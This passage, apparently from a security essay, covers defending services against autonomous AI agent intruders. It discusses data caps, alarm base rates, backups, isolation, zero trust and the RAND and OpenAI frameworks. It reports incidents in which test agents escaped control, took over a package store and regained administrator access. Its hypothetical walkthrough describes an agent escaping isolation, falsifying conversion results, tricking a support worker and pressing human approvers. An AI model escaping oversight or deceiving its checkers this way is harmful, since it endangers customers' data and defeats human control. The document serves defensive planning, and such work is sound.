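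$$\frac{10^{12}\text{ bytes}}{10^{6}\text{ bytes per second}} = 10^{6}\text{ seconds} \approx 11.6\text{ days}$$

The cap has to apply to all outgoing connections combined. An agent that controlled 100 machines, each with its own allowance of 1 MB a second, could move the terabyte in under three hours.

The same cap does almost nothing for small files:

| Data | Assumed size | Time to leave at 1 MB a second |
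|---|---|---|
| A file of production keys | 100 kB | 0.1 seconds |
| Records on 67,000 people | 67 MB | 67 seconds |
| A company's document archive | 100 GB | 28 hours |
| The weights of a large model | 1 TB | 11.6 days |

Some secrets are too small for a limit on outgoing data to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with research know-how, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation or pick up from a screen.

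For a customer database, a cap on records works better than a cap on bytes. Suppose a support desk opens 1,000 customer records on a normal day, and the company caps the whole desk at 2,000 a day. An agent with stolen logins could read only the spare 1,000 each day without disrupting the desk's work, so it would need 67 days to read 67,000 records. If it went faster, the staff would hit the cap before finishing their work, and somebody would ask why.

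Caps are harder to apply where customers download a lot of data. A video service can't limit its total traffic to 1 MB a second, but it can send films by one route and put a low cap on the route that leads to its internal systems.

Irreversible actions should require a delay, a second approval or both. If someone asks to delete a customer's archive, the service can notify the customer by another channel and wait 24 hours. A second person, working on a different device, can approve the release of new software. Saltzer and Schroeder favoured requiring two keys because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to compromise what they protect. Delays can be short. The gym could hold a cancelled place for an hour before offering it to the next person, which would have given the stranger a chance to object. It would need another rule for classes about to start.

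### Containment and the problem of false alarms

The earlier response-lag calculation explains why software has to take the first step against a fast intruder. False alarms limit how drastic that step can be. Suppose a company records 10 million events a day, and its detector wrongly flags 0.01% of the harmless ones. Since nearly all events are harmless, it raises about

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 1{,}000$$

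false alarms a day. At five minutes each, checking them would take 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people. If software instead disconnected a machine after every alarm, a company with 1,000 machines would disconnect each of them about once a day.

This is called the base-rate problem. The detector correctly ignores 99.99% of harmless events, but attacks are so rare that most of its alarms are still false. If an intruder causes 100 events in a day and the detector catches 90, it also raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of that day's alarms are genuine.

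A second detector can help. If it wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms, ten a day remain. If it also confirms 90% of the real ones, the pair catches 81 of the intruder's 100 events, which is still plenty to act on. Ten is an optimistic estimate, though, because an unusual but honest customer may well set off both detectors.

It's better to look for events that legitimate programs never cause. Rapid7 suggests watching for dataset-processing jobs that unexpectedly try to read stored secrets or contact internal services. Decoys work on the same principle, and OpenAI is adding them to its research systems.

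The response to an alarm should affect as little of the system as possible. If an alarm only restarts one file conversion on a fresh machine, 1,000 false alarms a day use some computing time and delay the affected customers by a few seconds. Software can reasonably restart a conversion on weak evidence, but it should disconnect a whole server only on strong evidence. Otherwise, an attacker could set off alarms on purpose and make the company's own defences cause an outage.

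For decisions that do need a person, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under this rule, the suspicious scan in June would probably have ended the test. But the company also allows up to 30 minutes to notify staff, so an agent might still have an hour to act. In CrowdStrike's data, the average criminal needed only 29 minutes to reach a second machine. OpenAI is also working on software that stops a test when nobody answers the alert. Stopping automatically is easier for a laboratory than for a shop that is serving customers.

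A company may use a language model to sort its alarms. SC Media argues that such a model isn't much use if it refuses to process real attack material. The hosted models refused to do this for Hugging Face. The system therefore needs simple rules that still work when the model refuses.

### Rebuilding, and testing the rules

SANS reports that after the July intrusion, Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean images. Its staff couldn't distinguish the benchmark code that the agents had scattered around from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence), so replacing the machines was safer than checking them file by file.

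That requires a clean copy that the intruder couldn't alter. Production machines should be able to add backups but not change or delete them, and the backup system should have its own administrators. Even they shouldn't be able to shorten how long it keeps each copy. Two weeks of backups wouldn't be enough, since about half of the intruders in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed for longer. Keeping one copy a month for two years costs little beyond the storage itself, though the company also needs a way to honour customers' requests to erase their data.

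Rebuilding a system does not by itself remove its flaws. OpenAI rebuilt its package store after agents took it over in late June, and brought it back online at 01:16 on 6 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet again less than 47 hours later, through a different flaw. In the attack later that month, other agents regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in a readable cache. A company therefore has to replace its credentials as well as its machines, and search for related flaws before reconnecting anything.

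Good rules can fail over time because engineers make many small changes, and two harmless ones may combine into a gap. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that normal use doesn't reveal such errors, because normal users don't try forbidden routes. Somebody therefore has to try those routes on purpose. For each release, the gym could have one test member attempt to cancel another's booking, and block the release if the attempt succeeded. A company can write a similar test for every important rule and run the whole set each hour.

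These tests catch only the failures that their writers thought of. OpenAI recommends that companies also use their own AI agents to attack their systems continuously. This should find more failures, but the company would then be running capable attackers itself, much as OpenAI was in July. The right place for them is a copy of the system with no real data and no internet connection.

Alarms also need testing. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) lists time-to-contain among the measures for judging the security of a company's own agents, and the same measure suits exercises in which testers act as intruders. If containment takes four hours on a Sunday, the company should learn that from an exercise before a real attack.

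### One service, from the first foothold

A hypothetical company with 40 employees turns scanned invoices into entries in its customers' accounts. It processes 100,000 uploaded files a day with a large, old conversion program, and it assumes somebody will eventually find a flaw in that program. Hugging Face's dataset previews involved a similar risk. CyberScoop calls isolation "a terrible last control" for such services, because one flaw in the isolation can give the attacker everything.

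The company therefore isolates each conversion and limits what an attacker could find inside. Every file gets a new virtual machine (a simulated computer) with a credential that lasts five minutes and can only read that file and write one result. The machine can connect only to the gateway. If each machine takes two seconds to start, the company needs about 56 extra machine-hours a day. At five cents an hour, these cost less than $3, so the system costs far less to run than to design.

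An agent now uploads a file that exploits the flaw and takes control of the virtual machine. There it finds its own invoice and a credential that will soon expire. It requests another customer's file, but the gateway denies the request. A legitimate conversion never makes such a request, so the monitoring system shuts down the machine within a second and saves the uploaded file for the engineers.

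The agent returns under a new account with a slightly different file. After the third such shutdown in an hour, the service queues all files of that type and pages an engineer. An attacker could use this rule to delay customers' invoices, but the delay would not expose the invoices to strangers.

Suppose the agent also knows a flaw in the isolation, and escapes to the physical server without making a suspicious request. The server runs five conversions at a time, each lasting 30 seconds. The company wipes and replaces every server after an hour, so even if nobody notices, the agent can read at most

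$$5 \times 120 = 600$$

invoices before it has to break in again. The server has no credential for the archive. If the agent can repeat the attack every hour, the loss could reach 14,400 invoices a day, so the company still needs to detect it.

The agent could also falsify the results. To detect this, the company converts a random 2% of invoices again on another server, with a different program. If the agent alters all 600, the company will almost certainly discover it. If it alters only one, perhaps to change the account number on a large payment, it has a 98% chance of escaping this check. The customer's approval of the payment is then a more important safeguard than anything on the server.

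Next, the agent tricks a support worker into installing a program and takes over her laptop. Like her, it can now open the files of customers who have asked for help that day, up to the desk's daily cap, but it cannot export the customer list without approval from one of her colleagues. If the agent finds a way to delete the production archive, the company restores it from the protected backups and loses perhaps a day's work.

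The gateway remains the most dangerous place for a flaw, since all the data passes through it. If a year's invoices come to about 7 TB, an agent would need 81 days to copy them at an outgoing limit of 1 MB a second. But it could copy 86 GB on the first day, or about 430,000 invoices at 200 kB each. The company should keep the gateway small and write it in a memory-safe language. The gateway would also be the best component to verify.

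### How existing frameworks compare

The approach called zero trust covers most of the first two requirements. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's publication 800-207, defines it as granting no trust merely because of where a device is or who owns it. A company assumes that an attacker is already inside its network, and checks both the user and the device before opening a session. The misconfigured router in Zero Energy violated this approach by trusting connections that appeared to come from inside.

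Zero trust mainly controls who gets access, and does less to limit the harm a person or program with valid access can do. It wouldn't have corrected the gym's missing rule, and a connector with a valid identity and unlimited rights could pass its checks. Rose and colleagues list stolen credentials, denial of service and attacks on the decision process among the threats that remain. They also say that attackers' response to zero trust needs more research. A company that buys a "zero trust" product therefore still needs damage limits, protected backups and a fast response.

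RAND's framework rates security by the attackers a system can withstand. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND's 2024 report, which Irregular's chief executive co-wrote, identifies 38 ways to steal a model and estimates which classes of attacker could use each. It then defines five security levels. The talk *Security* explains that a level 1 system can fend off amateurs, a level 3 system can fend off more advanced criminal groups or insiders, and level 5 is for systems that are a nation state's priority target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes level 5 as security that could "plausibly thwart" the top-priority operations of the world's most capable attackers.

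The levels are a sensible way to match spending to danger, but agents change what each class of attacker can do. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run against Zero Energy cost $168, which an amateur could afford. RAND based its estimates on interviews with 32 experts conducted by 2024, so a system that was safe from amateurs then may not be safe now. An owner can keep the levels and revise the list of attacks each one must withstand.

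RAND's study also covered only the theft of weights, not tampering or loss of service, so a company that copied its framework unchanged would have no plan for ransomware.

OpenAI's plan is the closest of the three to the full set of requirements. It includes independent layers, monitoring for unusual volumes of data, constant testing and automatic shutdown. Its principles deserve more confidence than its execution, because the plan is a list of intentions that OpenAI wrote just after losing control of its agents, and the September incidents show that publishing it did not solve the problem.

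### Cost, old systems, outages and people

Many owners will object that they can't afford this. SANS, which sells security training, found that the defence against the July attack relied mostly on the standard playbook, "executed faster and at a greater scale". Several of the requirements are settings in products that companies already have, such as backups that nobody can delete early and administrator rights that expire, and a small firm should start with those.

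Whether larger changes are worthwhile depends on the risk. Suppose the invoice company spends $300,000 on its redesign, and a successful attack would cost $800,000, as in the earlier ransomware model. If the redesign lowers the yearly chance of a successful attack from 20% to 5%, it saves an average of $120,000 a year and pays for itself in two and a half years. If it lowers the chance from 2% to 0.5%, it takes 25 years to pay for itself. Cheap agents make the first case more common, but they don't make the redesign worthwhile for every company.

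Old systems are harder to defend because many can't check a short-lived credential or even a second password. Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to move to zero trust one use at a time and run it alongside older defences. An owner can put a gateway in front of an old factory controller and let through only the few commands the plant needs, but anyone who gets past the gateway can still exploit the controller's flaws. If the owner can't isolate a machine, moving valuable data off it may be the best remaining option.

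Defences also cause outages. Saltzer and Schroeder noted in 1975 that withdrawing someone's access at once may severely disrupt their work, while letting them finish may expose sensitive data. A hospital can't refuse a nurse a patient's records just because her device failed a health check. It can give her emergency access to that patient's records and review it afterwards. An agent might misuse this exception, so the hospital should limit how many patients' records any one account can open this way.

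People remain a weak point in any design that asks them for approval. An agent can write a convincing request and send it again in different words. If an approver wrongly accepts one false request in 100, an agent that sends 70 has about an even chance of getting at least one approved. If two approvers must both agree and they judge independently, the chance falls to 0.7%, but in practice the second may trust the first.

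Asking people for approval less often helps, because someone who approves 200 requests a day will stop reading them, while someone who sees two a week may phone the supposed sender to check. The approval screen should describe the consequences in plain words, such as "this will delete 12,000 customers' files". The system should also block a sender after a few refused requests. Smith says that psychological acceptability is more often ignored than honoured, and cost is often the reason. Saving money there is unwise if a tired person's approval is the last barrier before an irreversible act.
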